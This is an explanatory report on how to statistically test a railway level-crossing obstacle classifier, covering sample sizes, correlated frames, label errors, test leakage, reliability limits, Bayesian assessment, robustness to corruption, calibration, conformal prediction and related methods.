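Frames from one video clip, like runway pictures from one approach, are not independent. If a clip shows a car stalled on the tracks, the classifier will probably get nearly all the frames right or nearly all of them wrong.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation *r*. It is 0 if the result on one frame is no guide to the result on another from the same clip, and 1 if all the frames in a clip succeed or fail together. With *N* frames in total and *m* in each clip, the test is worth roughly this many independent images:

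N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.5, 10,000 frames from 100 clips are equivalent to 10,000 / 50.5, or about 200, independent images. If the classifier makes no mistakes, 10,000 independent images would support a miss rate below about 1 in 3,300, but these frames support only about 1 in 67. Recording the same 100 scenes for ten times as long would give 100,000 frames, still equivalent to about 200 independent images. Filming 100 new scenes would double that number.

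Only the correlation between errors matters, and the laboratory cannot estimate it if the classifier makes no errors. The cautious solution is to count each clip once, as a miss if the classifier would have let a train through at any point. Separate clips may still be related if they come from the same crossing on the same foggy morning, so the laboratory should spread its staged scenes over many places and days.

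### Small groups

If wheelchair users appear in 2% of 3,000 blocked scenes, the test contains 60 pictures of them. Even if the classifier gets all 60 right, it could still miss nearly 5% of wheelchair users, at 95% confidence. Getting all 3,000 scenes right would support an overall miss rate below 1 in 1,000, about a fiftieth of that.

To support the limit of 1 in 1,000 for wheelchair users alone, the laboratory would need about 3,000 scenes that include them. Doing the same for children, cyclists, people lying down and large animals would bring the total to about 15,000. This is much more expensive, but the laboratory can stage the scenes it needs instead of waiting for each group to appear.

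The partners have to name the groups before the test, because analysts who search the results afterwards can nearly always find some combination, such as cyclists in the rain on Tuesdays, that scored badly by chance. If the budget doesn't cover enough scenes for every group, the report can still give the number of scenes and the upper limit on the error rate for each one, so that nobody mistakes 60 correct labels for proof of safety.

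### Rare obstacles and false alarms

A classifier can be very accurate and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 scene in 1,000 is blocked, which is ten times as many as assumed above. The classifier detects 99.9% of blocked scenes and wrongly labels 1% of clear scenes "blocked". In a million closures:

- 1,000 scenes are blocked, and the classifier detects 999 of them.
- 999,000 scenes are clear, and the classifier raises a false alarm for 9,990 of them.

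Ten of every eleven alarms are therefore false. If only 1 in 10,000 closures had an obstacle, 99 of every 100 alarms would be false. A signaller at a crossing with 50 closures a day would then see a false alarm every two days but a real obstacle only about twice a year, and might understandably begin to distrust the alarm.

A test set with 3,000 blocked and 3,000 clear scenes can hide this problem, because the same classifier would raise about 2,997 correct alarms and 30 false ones, so only 1% of its alarms would be false. The laboratory should therefore report the miss rate and the false alarm rate separately, so that the railway can combine them with its own estimate of how often something blocks the tracks. If 1 scene in 1,000 is blocked, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1% for about half the alarms to be real.

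### Errors in the labels

When a classifier is nearly perfect, labelling mistakes can decide whether it passes a test. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the scenes labelled "blocked" is really clear. In a test with 3,000 such scenes and no misses allowed, a perfect classifier would disagree with about three of the labels and have only a 5% chance of passing.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If both the labeller and the classifier overlook a man in a grey coat, the laboratory counts a wrong "clear" as a correct one. Using two labellers helps less than one might expect, because a person who is hard for one to see is usually hard for the other. If each overlooked 2% of the people on the tracks and their mistakes were independent, both would overlook 1 in 2,500 people. In practice the figure will be higher.

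The labellers shouldn't see each other's answers or the classifier's. When they disagree, a third expert can decide, perhaps using the frames from just before and after. The laboratory should keep the scenes that remain doubtful and report them separately, because removing them would exclude many of the scenes that the classifier is most likely to get wrong.

Developers will reasonably ask the laboratory to check every apparent miss. But if nobody checks the apparent successes, corrections can only improve the score, so the laboratory should also recheck a random sample of the successes.

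Staged scenes largely avoid these problems, because the testers know that a person was on the tracks without having to spot them in the picture. For scenes from ordinary traffic, a second sensor or a staff member at the crossing could provide a similar check.

### Keeping the test unseen

If test pictures leak into the training data, the classifier may recognise the pictures rather than the obstacles in them. Suppose the classifier has memorised training pictures that are nearly identical to half of the 3,000 blocked scenes. Only the other 1,500 scenes then test it properly, so a perfect score supports a miss rate below 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000. The problem is worse if most of the foggy pictures leaked.

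Test data can leak into training without anyone acting dishonestly. A developer may have bought video from the same crossing, or may have started with a model that another company trained on pictures from the internet. NIST withholds test data from developers partly to reduce this risk. The crossing project could also take its test pictures after the developer has handed over the finished classifier, so that none of them could have been used in training.

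MIT Lincoln Laboratory describes two ways to run a test without giving the developer the answers. The laboratory can send the pictures without labels, and the developer returns its classifier's labels for scoring. Alternatively, the developer can deliver the classifier for the laboratory to run, as in NIST's face tests, and the laboratory can then reuse the pictures. The first method suits a research comparison, but in an approval test a developer could look at the unlabelled pictures and correct the classifier's worst mistakes by hand.

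The laboratory can also ask the developer to predict the classifier's test score. A result much worse than predicted suggests that the developer has fitted the classifier too closely to its own pictures.

Repeated use makes a test set's results less reliable, even if the test set stays secret. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions, each with a true miss rate of 1%, to a test with 3,000 blocked scenes. Each version will miss 30 on average. If their errors are independent, the best version will miss only about 20 by chance, so the developer will appear to have reduced the miss rate by a third without improving anything. Real versions tend to make many of the same mistakes, which reduces this effect. But detailed feedback can increase it if the developer uses that feedback to choose new training pictures.

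The partners can allow a few attempts on the same pictures if they set a stricter pass mark. To keep the chance of passing an inadequate classifier to at most 5% over five attempts, they can limit it to 1% for each attempt. With no misses allowed, this takes about 4,600 blocked scenes instead of 3,000. The calculation holds only if the laboratory reports nothing but "pass" or "fail". Once the developer has seen which pictures caused a failure, the laboratory needs new ones. MIT Lincoln Laboratory prefers a completely new test set for each test in any case.

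### Why tests can't show a rate of one in a billion

Regulators have demanded far lower failure rates than any of these tests could establish. For some critical aircraft systems, the limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, according to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993).

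In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test such a system in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They assumed a failure probability of 1 in a billion for a ten-hour flight. With one copy being tested, the first failure would take more than 1.1 million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years, and a single failure is too little evidence for a reliable estimate.

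Engineers could instead fix each fault as they find it and extrapolate the improvement, but later faults are rarer, so each one takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over the first six fixes. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the aviation target, and the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years to appear.

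A fix can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except by running the program for a long time without failure. For the same reason, the laboratory can't safely add a classifier's successes from before retraining to those from after.

The benefit of redundancy depends on independent failures, as with the two crossing detectors discussed earlier. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, researchers gave a million inputs to 27 separately written versions of one program, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would imply. Testing for rare joint failures is as hard as testing a single highly reliable system. If two programs fail together once in 10 million hours, a laboratory that tested them for a century would most likely never see a joint failure.

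Suppose the camera at the crossing misses 1 in 1,000 obstacles and a radar detects 96% of those. Together they would just meet the limit of 1 in 25,000. Testing the camera on 3,000 scenes and the radar separately would not show that the pair meets this limit, because the radar may do worse on the obstacles that the camera misses. Without an assumption about how their failures are related, the laboratory still has to test the pair together on about 75,000 blocked scenes.

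Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion as Butler and Finelli with a different argument. An observer who has no prior opinion about a program and watches it run for some time without failure can give it a 50% chance of running at least as long again before it fails. To have even odds of a billion more hours without failure, the observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours. Someone who wants even odds of a million hours but can test for only 1,000 must believe almost from the start that the program will run that long.

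These arguments don't set a fixed limit for all systems. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complain in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that other writers credit them with hard limits they never proposed, such as 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. What a test can show depends on the system, the budget and the speed of the computers. Butler and Finelli had likewise accepted that testing a system with rare inputs is feasible if each input takes only a fraction of a second.

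The crossing camera is such a system. At a tenth of a second per picture, 1,000 computers could process 3 billion pictures in less than four days. The bottleneck is getting 3 billion independent pictures with correct labels. At the 20 seconds per picture that Daedalean's labellers needed, labelling alone would take about 17 million hours. Staging the 75,000 scenes needed for a limit of 1 in 25,000 is feasible by comparison, since teams at ten crossings could do it in 150 days if each staged 50 scenes a day.

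A mathematical proof could in principle replace most of the testing. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) suggests proving that a program is correct on most inputs and testing it on the rest. If the unproved inputs make up less than a billionth of those the program will receive, even failure on all of them would be tolerable. For a classifier, such a proof would require a definition of "blocked" in terms of pixels, which no one knows how to write.

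According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding level, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Adding evidence from before the test

A classifier that passes a test at the 95% confidence level can be much less than 95% likely to be good. Suppose developers submit 100 classifiers to the 2,995-scene zero-miss test. Ninety are bad and miss 1 in 1,000 obstacles, and ten are good and miss 1 in 10,000. On average, 4.5 of the bad ones and 7.4 of the good ones will pass, so more than a third of those that pass are bad. To judge how likely a particular classifier is to be good, the regulator also needs some idea of how likely that was before the test.

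Bayesian statistics combines such a prior belief with the test results. The usual method requires a complete curve that gives a probability for every possible miss rate. Few assessors could justify one, and a curve chosen for convenience can make the result unjustifiably optimistic. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a conservative method that requires only a single belief from the assessor, such as "I am 75% confident that the miss rate is no higher than 1 in 250,000". The method then uses the curve that gives the least favourable result among all those that fit this belief.

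Let θ be the prior confidence, ε the ambitious rate to which it refers, and *p* the rate the regulator requires. After *n* scenes without a miss, the confidence that the classifier meets the requirement is at least:

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The worst case behind this formula is simple. If the assessor's belief is right, the miss rate is exactly ε, the worst value it allows. If the belief is wrong, the rate is only just above *p*, where a bad classifier is hardest to expose. With ε at 1 in 250,000 and *p* at 1 in 25,000, reaching 95% confidence takes the following number of scenes:

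| Confidence before the test | Blocked scenes needed without a miss |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 20,800 |
| 75% | about 51,300 |
| 50% | about 81,800 |
| 10% | about 142,800 |

The ordinary test needs about 75,000 scenes, so the method saves work only if the assessor starts out fairly confident. With 75% prior confidence, a single miss raises the requirement from 51,300 scenes to about 163,000, even if the assessor can rule out miss rates below 1 in 2.5 million.

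*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) extends the approach to classifiers with two kinds of error by treating misses and false alarms as separate unknowns. This matters for the crossing, where a good record on false alarms shouldn't make anyone less concerned about misses.

#### What the prior belief must rest on

The method's reliability depends on how well the 75% prior belief is justified. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, list several kinds of evidence that could support a prior belief: long successful operation elsewhere, detailed analysis of parts of the code, and the quality of the development process. For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues place much of their hope in simple safety subsystems that can stop the car and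 may not need machine learning. Engineers can verify these subsystems with established methods, and records of similar systems can show how often such verification has been right.

Less evidence is available for a classifier on its own. Suppose a developer points to ten earlier cameras that all met the goal of 1 in 250,000. By a standard formula that Littlewood and Strigini use, ten successes in ten attempts give a chance of 11/12, or about 92%, that the next will succeed. That would justify the top row of the table. But showing that even one of those cameras met the goal would take about 750,000 blocked scenes without a miss, ten times as many as the ordinary test of the new camera. The new camera would also have to be similar to the old ones, and there is no accepted measure of similarity between software products.

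The crossing project would therefore do better to base its prior belief on a simple second safeguard than on the developer's reputation. The belief must also be independent of the test pictures, or the assessor will count the same evidence twice. Salako and Muhammad show that the least favourable curve changes with the claim, so an assumption that is cautious for one claim may be optimistic for another. The partners therefore have to choose the claim first.

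#### When a perfect score is suspicious

A long run of successes can eventually reduce confidence in a system. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider an assessor who suspects that the test results may not be independent. At first, each success raises the assessor's confidence. But after a very long run without failure, the assessor has to take more seriously the possibility that the tests were too easy or that the scoring overlooked failures.

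The effect can be large. Suppose an assessor is 70% confident that a simple nuclear safety system has no faults, and thinks there is a 10% chance that its test results tend to cluster. In the worst case, even an unlimited number of successful tests can't raise the assessor's confidence above about 87.5%. For a system that can't plausibly be perfect, such as a classifier, the worst case is that confidence rises for a while and then falls as successful tests accumulate. A few isolated failures can even leave the assessor more confident than no failures would, because they suggest that the test was able to find failures and that failures don't tend to cluster.

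This result depends on taking the least favourable view at every step, so a regulator needn't reject a camera for doing too well. But the result does give the laboratory a reason to check its test. The laboratory could include some obstacles at the edge of what the camera can see, and feed a few deliberately wrong labels into the scoring software to make sure it counts them as misses.

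## Testing under changed conditions and predicting errors

A laboratory that films level crossings for one winter measures how well the classifier performs in that winter's weather, with those cameras and at those sites. The railway also needs to know how well the classifier will perform when these conditions change, and which scenes shouldn't be left to it. Testers can investigate the effect of changes by deliberately varying the conditions. Predicting individual errors requires other methods, each of which must also be tested.

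### Artificial fog, blur and noise

The easiest approach is to have a program add fog, blur or noise in graded steps to pictures with known labels, and to record how accuracy falls. Hendrycks and Dietterich made this a standard test in 2019 with ImageNet-C, which applies such corruptions at five strengths to pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) reports that ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, correctly labelled 75.9% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, 60.7% after a strong change in brightness, and 10.0% with strong motion blur. BiT, a larger model trained on about 300 million extra pictures, scored 86.2%, 72.3% and 51.5% on the same tests. Scale helped a great deal, but BiT still lost more than a third of its accuracy to blur.

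Newer vision-language models also have uneven weaknesses. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested models that anyone can download on 869 multiple-choice questions about pictures, a task close to classification. They altered the pictures in 133 ways, and how severe a change looked was a poor guide to how much it lowered accuracy. Severe darkening lowered the accuracy of nine models by only 1.6 percentage points on average, while mild glass blur, which resembles a view through frosted glass, lowered it by 8.1 points. Turning the picture upside down lowered accuracy more than 39 of the 42 graded corruptions did at full strength.

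Saxena and colleagues also removed the pictures, and the models still answered 38 to 45% of the questions correctly from the text alone. The most damaging alteration lowered Molmo2-8B's accuracy by 33.9 points, about 70% of what that model had gained from the pictures. Small differences between models mean little, since an accuracy of 88% on 869 questions has a margin of error of about 2 points either way. The models were fairly small, so stronger ones may do better.

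In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on 849 questions with 19 corruptions at five strengths. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy while making the probabilities behind the answers less reliable, so accuracy alone can miss the damage. At the crossing, for example, light rain might lower the score for "blocked" from 0.95 to 0.55. The label would still be right, but slightly heavier rain could change it. Sui and colleagues deliberately kept questions on which small models changed their answers under corruption, so their results don't estimate how often models fail on ordinary pictures.

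Buyers can't assume that the most accurate model is also the most robust. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark of 14 corruptions in which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated. It also cites tests of 84 versions of CLIP, a model that can classify pictures by matching them to written labels. In those tests, the design of the image-processing part strongly affected sensitivity to blur.

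Artificial corruption is useful because it keeps the scene the same, so if adding fog changes the label, the fog must be the reason. MIT Lincoln Laboratory wants accuracy to decline gracefully as conditions worsen, and adding fog in increasing amounts can reveal a sudden collapse. But a common fog program lays a random pattern over the whole picture, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones and makes drivers switch on their lights. Also, corrupting 3,000 scenes in 95 ways produces 285,000 pictures, but they still show only 3,000 independent scenes.

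### New sites and staged scenes

Pictures from sites and cameras not used in training contain changes that nobody thought to simulate. ObjectNet, a test set from 2019, shows familiar objects from unusual viewpoints and against varied backgrounds. D'Amour and colleagues measured ResNet-50's accuracy on ObjectNet at 25.9% and BiT's at 52.0%. These figures are only roughly comparable with accuracy on ImageNet, because ObjectNet covers only some of the same classes.

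WILDS, a later collection, uses shifts that occur in practice, such as wildlife cameras at new locations and tissue slides from new hospitals. *OODBench* (2026) automatically sorts existing pictures into ordinary and shifted ones, which saves labour. A railway would still have to check that the shifted pictures differ in ways that matter at a crossing.

For the crossing camera, the developer could train on eleven crossings, test on a twelfth, and repeat this until each of the twelve had been the test site once. The laboratory would keep further crossings for its own tests. The number of sites matters more than the number of pictures. A classifier that works well at three randomly chosen new crossings could still fail at up to 63% of similar crossings, at 95% confidence. Lowering that figure to 5% would take 59 crossings without a failure.

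A poor result at a new site is also hard to explain, because the camera, the light and the traffic may all differ. The laboratory can narrow down the cause by moving the old camera to the new site, or by taking pairs of pictures that differ in only one respect.

Testing at new sites or adding artificial fog will not produce many rare scenes. *Robust AI for ADS*, a 2023 NIST slide deck on automated driving systems, gives the example of a person climbing out of a manhole. Cameras on cars record mostly uneventful driving, so developers seldom have such pictures. At the time, NIST was acquiring an automated test vehicle and working with a Virginia Tech institute that has its own test road. A team could stage dangerous scenes safely there.

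A team can stage only what it has imagined, and its volunteers may stand in more visible places than real trespassers do. Simulation allows more dangerous scenes, but someone has to show that the results also hold on real tracks. Suppose the team stages 100 scenes on real tracks and recreates them in a simulator, and the classifier misses the obstacle in five real scenes and five simulated ones. The totals match, but if the five simulated scenes don't correspond to the five real ones, the simulator is a poor guide to which real obstacles the classifier will miss.

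### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two classifiers with the same test score can behave differently in use, even if the developer trained both on the same pictures with the same program. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that the training data and the usual test don't determine which of many equally good models the developer gets.

If a developer stages every "blocked" picture on one sunny afternoon, as in the earlier example, a car and its shadow predict the label equally well. Training starts from random parameter values, so one run may produce a classifier that depends mainly on the car and another, one that depends on the shadow. The two classifiers will score the same on pictures taken in sunshine but not on pictures taken under cloud.

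This differs from cases where the misleading cue helps on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Any training run optimized for the best score would tend to produce a classifier that uses those marks. With the shadow, some runs may produce a sound classifier, but the usual test can't identify them.

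D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, changing only the random seed. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary pictures but 2.4 points on strongly pixelated ones. They also trained ten versions of a classifier for diabetic eye disease. Two were about equally well calibrated for the four camera types used in training, but their calibration clearly differed for a fifth. The fifth camera supplied only 287 pictures, against 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical check suggested that the smaller sample didn't fully explain the wider spread in accuracy. The evidence for differences between skin types was weaker, and they call it exploratory.

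The random start explains only a small part of the accuracy lost on ImageNet-C. Pixelation cut the average accuracy of ResNet-50 by 56 points, far more than the differences between versions. Retraining is therefore unlikely to fix a classifier that does badly in fog. But when the limit is 1 miss in 25,000, small differences can decide whether a version is acceptable, so the laboratory should test the exact version that the railway will install.

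### What IEEE and ISO/IEC ask of testers

*Standard for Robustness Testing and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-based Image Recognition* (2023), from the engineering association IEEE, covers recognition services that customers use through a software interface. Its working group represented twelve organisations, mostly Chinese companies and research institutes, none of them a regulator.

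Before the test, the requester and the tester agree on the images, the corruptions and their strengths. The tester should run the classifier on at least 10,000 clean images, then on the same images with one corruption at a time. A separate part covers deliberate attacks. The report has to describe the steps and settings, and the requester receives enough information to repeat the test.

The standard recommends both an average score and a worst-case score. The worst-case score counts an image as correct only if the service labels it correctly under every corruption. Suppose fog, blur and noise each cause errors on 10% of scenes, so the average score is 90%. The worst-case score is also 90% if the errors all fall on the same scenes, but 70% if each corruption causes errors on different scenes. The worst-case score is more useful to a railway that has to run trains in all weathers.

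Several choices could make the result look better than it is. If only 2% of 10,000 images show an obstacle, the test contains just 200 such images, far too few to show that the miss rate is low. The standard also lets the parties count an answer as correct if the right label is among the classifier's top *K* choices. With two labels and a *K* of 2, every answer would count as correct. The standard sets no pass mark, so the regulator has to set one.

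The international standards bodies ISO and IEC treat robustness more broadly in their 24029 series. The first part, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), sets out six steps: state the goals, plan the tests, run them, analyse the results, interpret them, and decide whether the classifier has met the goals. If it hasn't, the team goes back and may modify the measures. Changing the measures is sensible in research, but in an approval test it could let a developer replace a measure after failing it.

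The second part (2023) covers mathematical proof. A proof might establish that a classifier gives one picture of a car the same label at every rotation of up to 5 degrees. Such a proof covers every angle in that range, which no set of test pictures can do, but it applies only to that picture.

The third part, on statistical methods, fits the crossing project best, although the text of December 2025 is a draft and may change. BSI (2026), the British standards body, issued it in February 2026. The draft requires the organisation to:

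- define where the system will be used and which disturbances it must withstand
- set and justify thresholds before the assessment
- test each disturbance separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations
- compare each part of the operating conditions with its own threshold
- collect new data regularly once the system is in use, and test again

The rule on combinations fills a gap in the IEEE test, since a camera may work in fog and in darkness but fail on a foggy night. Separate thresholds would also prevent good daytime results from hiding bad ones after dark, which happened with the overall figure for the runway-steering network.

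One of the draft's methods, however, measures only the drop in performance. Suppose camera C misses 5% of obstacles in clear weather and 6% in fog, while camera D misses 0.1% and 2%. If the largest allowed drop is 1.5 points, C passes and D fails, though D misses far fewer obstacles in both conditions. The crossing project should therefore also limit the miss rate in each condition.

### Calibration

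Scores would be a simple way to predict errors if they were calibrated, so that labels with a score of 0.9 were right 90% of the time. The usual measure of how far they fall short is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts *N* pictures into bins by the score of the chosen label and calculates:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − average score_b|

Here n_b is the number of pictures in bin *b*. Suppose 1,000 pictures fall into two bins. The first has 800 pictures with an average score of 0.98, and 97% of their labels are right. The second has 200 with an average score of 0.80, but only 65% of their labels are right. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.15, or 0.038. This looks small, although the scores in the second bin are far too high.

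A low ECE doesn't make a classifier useful. If 98% of scenes are clear, a program that always answers "clear" with a score of 0.98 has an ECE of zero and misses every obstacle. ECE also depends on how the tester chooses the bins. Calibration is still worth checking because an operator who sets a minimum score of 0.99 needs to know how often answers with scores that high are correct, preferably for "clear" and "blocked" separately.

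Developers can often improve calibration without retraining by dividing the raw numbers inside the classifier by a constant before calculating the scores. In the earlier example, halving the raw numbers 3 and 0 lowers the score for "clear" from 0.95 to 0.82 without changing the label. The developer chooses the constant that makes the scores best fit a set of labelled pictures, so the correction may not suit pictures from a new camera. The retinal classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues tested agreed closely on pictures from familiar cameras but disagreed on pictures from the unfamiliar one.

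A model's confidence is reassuring only if someone has checked it against correct labels under the same conditions. The ISO/IEC draft suggests that consistently confident predictions indicate higher robustness, but Sui and colleagues found that corruption made some models more confident in wrong answers.

### Letting the classifier refuse

The railway doesn't have to accept an answer for every scene. With abstention, the system gives no label when the score is too low, and the signals hold the train or a person checks the crossing. Testers can plot the error rate against the share of images answered. Here are invented results for 10,000 scenes:

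| Minimum score | Share answered | Wrong labels among those answered | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 36 | 0.4% |
| 0.99 | 70% | 7 | 0.1% |

If the error rate falls steeply as the system refuses more low-scoring scenes, the classifier's mistakes tend to have low scores. If the errors were spread evenly over all scores, the error rate would stay at 1% however many scenes the system refused. For the crossing, the partners should draw a separate curve for wrong "clear" labels.

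At a crossing with 50 closures a day, refusing 30% of scenes means 15 extra checks a day, probably bunched together in bad weather. If a signaller makes those checks, they would have to judge more than about 97% of the 3,000 refused scenes correctly to bring the total number of errors below 100. These scenes are likely to be the hardest for a person watching a screen too.

Better estimates of uncertainty could reduce the number of needless refusals. NIST's slides describe two such methods. One runs a network 50 times while randomly switching off parts of it, and the other compares about 200 separately trained networks. Both are slow for a moving car, but a crossing camera has more time because the barriers are already down. The slides also distinguish noise, such as rain on the lens, from a lack of knowledge, such as when a kind of vehicle was missing from training. New training pictures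 may fix a lack of knowledge, but they can't recover what the rain has hidden.

### Conformal prediction at the crossing

Conformal prediction turns scores into a set of possible labels with a stated error rate. It works with any classifier and doesn't assume that the scores are calibrated. The laboratory needs labelled pictures that played no part in training, and the procedure is short:

1. Take 999 such pictures. For each, calculate 1 minus the score of the correct label, so that a high number means the classifier did badly.
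2. Choose an error allowance, here 10%.
3. Sort the 999 numbers and take the one in place (999 + 1) × (1 − 0.1) = 900, counting from the smallest. This is the threshold.
4. For a new picture, calculate 1 minus the score for each label, and keep every label for which the result is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.6, so a label needs a score of at least 0.4 to be included. If a new scene scores 0.95 for "clear" and 0.05 for "blocked", the result contains only "clear", and the train may proceed. If the scores are 0.55 and 0.45, the result contains both labels, and the signals hold the train.

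The guarantee is based on ranking. If the new picture comes from the same source as the other 999, its number is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case the result contains the correct label.

A threshold as high as 0.6 implies that the classifier mislabelled at least 100 of the 999 pictures. For a better classifier the threshold might be 0.03, and a result with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 would contain no label. The signals should hold the train then too. With a stricter error allowance, the threshold rises and some results again contain both labels.

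The 10% allowance is an average over all images. If only 2% of scenes are blocked, the method could leave out "blocked" for every one of them and still meet the guarantee. A better version uses only blocked scenes in the first step, so the guarantee applies to obstacles. The smallest allowance that 999 blocked scenes can support is 1 miss in 1,000, and 1 in 25,000 needs 24,999 scenes. Even then, the guarantee is an average over all the sets of pictures the laboratory might have collected, and there is a 37% chance that the threshold it obtains allows more than 1 miss in 25,000. To be 95% confident that the threshold stays within that limit, the laboratory needs about 75,000 blocked scenes, as in the ordinary test.

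Similarly, an average error rate can hide differences between weather conditions. Suppose the result omits the correct label in 7.8% of scenes in clear air and 30% in fog. If a tenth of scenes are foggy, as in the calibration pictures, the overall rate is 10%. In a month when half the scenes are foggy, it rises to almost 19%. The mathematics is still correct, but it assumes that new pictures come from the same source as the calibration pictures, and they no longer do. Separate thresholds for fog and clear air would help, provided the railway can measure fog reliably.

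Conformal prediction is rightly popular as a way to set a threshold openly instead of guessing one. But it doesn't improve a weak classifier or limit delays. A classifier that can barely tell the two labels apart would meet the guarantee by stopping nearly every train.

### Flagging unfamiliar images

An out-of-distribution detector tries to spot unfamiliar pictures. It may look for low scores from the network, or compare the network's internal response to a new picture with its responses to the training pictures. If snow covers the lens, even a crude detector might stop the system from confidently reporting "clear".

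*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) distinguishes semantic shift, in which a new kind of thing appears, from covariate shift, in which familiar things look different. An ostrich on railway tracks would be a semantic shift, while installing a new camera on the railway could cause a covariate shift. The benchmark also takes into account how close the new images are in meaning to the familiar ones. A detector that can tell an office from a level crossing may still be unable to recognise an unusual level crossing.

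Even a good detector of unfamiliar images can be poor at detecting the classifier's errors. A new streetlight may trigger it although the classifier still works correctly. A man in a grey coat on a familiar grey road may not trigger it, even if the classifier misses him, because almost the whole picture looks normal. Detectors based on the classifier's scores can also fail because a classifier can give high scores to things that were not in its training data.

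The laboratory should therefore count how many wrong "clear" labels the detector catches. If it catches 30 of 40, all in fog, and the 10 it misses are people in dark clothes, the railway knows which danger remains. The railway also needs to know the false alarm rate. At a crossing that closes 50 times a day, a detector that flags 5% of ordinary scenes would stop two or three trains a day unnecessarily.

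### Estimating accuracy without labels

The pictures a camera takes at a new crossing are usually unlabelled, but some methods can still estimate the classifier's accuracy from them. One method uses the classifier's confidence score for each picture. If the classifier was wrong on 2% of labelled test scenes, the tester finds the score below which 2% of those scenes fell, say 0.8. If 5% of scenes at the new crossing score below 0.8, the estimated error rate there is 5%.

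Another method compares classifiers that differ only in their random start. When they give different labels to the same picture, at least one must be wrong. The figures published by D'Amour and colleagues allow a rough trial. The table scales up the disagreement on ObjectNet by the ratio of errors to disagreements on ImageNet:

| Model | Disagreement on ImageNet | Error rate on ImageNet | Disagreement on ObjectNet | Estimated error rate on ObjectNet | Actual error rate on ObjectNet |
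|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16.0% | 24.1% | 50.9% | 77% | 74.1% |
| BiT | 6.4% | 13.8% | 25.3% | 55% | 48.0% |

The estimates are close enough for an operator to use them to detect that something has gone badly wrong. Part of the match may be luck, because ObjectNet covers only some of ImageNet's classes, and the models already disagreed more often on the ImageNet pictures from those classes.

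Both methods assume that the link between errors and low scores, or between errors and disagreement, stays the same at the new site. The unlabelled pictures cannot confirm this. If mud on the lens caused every version to output "clear" with a score of 0.99, both methods would give a high accuracy estimate, even if those outputs were wrong.

These estimates are least reliable for missed obstacles, the dangerous error. If an obstacle is present in 1 of every 10,000 closures, missing every obstacle would add only 0.01 percentage points to the overall error rate. The railway could use the estimates to decide when to send someone to label pictures or stage obstacles, but they can't replace a measured miss rate.

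### Explanation maps

An explanation map colours the parts of a picture that most influenced the label. If the map for a correct "blocked" label highlights a car's shadow but not the car, the developer has good reason to suspect that the classifier is relying on the shadow. Engineers can then test this by removing the shadow from 200 pictures and counting how many labels change. Without the maps, testers might never have thought of shadows.

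It is much harder to tell from a map whether the classifier will be right about the next picture. The ISO/IEC draft warns that each analysis is valid for only one input, that results can vary widely between inputs, and that people interpret them subjectively. For example, a map that highlights a stalled car is no evidence that the classifier will detect a person beside it.

Some saliency maps may not reflect what the network has learned. Testers can check this by replacing the network's parameters with random numbers and drawing the map again. When Adebayo and colleagues tried this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), the maps from some popular methods barely changed. Such a map may only trace the edges of objects, which looks convincing to a person whatever the network does.

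The crossing project could test whether maps help people predict errors. It could show 200 scenes to two groups of signallers, give only one group the maps, and ask both to predict which labels are wrong. Half the labels should be wrong, so that nobody can score well by trusting every label. If the group with maps predicts no better, or merely trusts the classifier more, only the engineers should use the maps, as a source of ideas for further tests.

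## Testing against deliberate changes to the image

Fog and camera noise rarely produce the exact combination of pixel changes that a classifier handles worst, but an attacker can search for it. Tests with random disturbances are therefore a poor guide to performance under attack. Testers instead estimate robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that get the right label and keep it under every change the testers allow.

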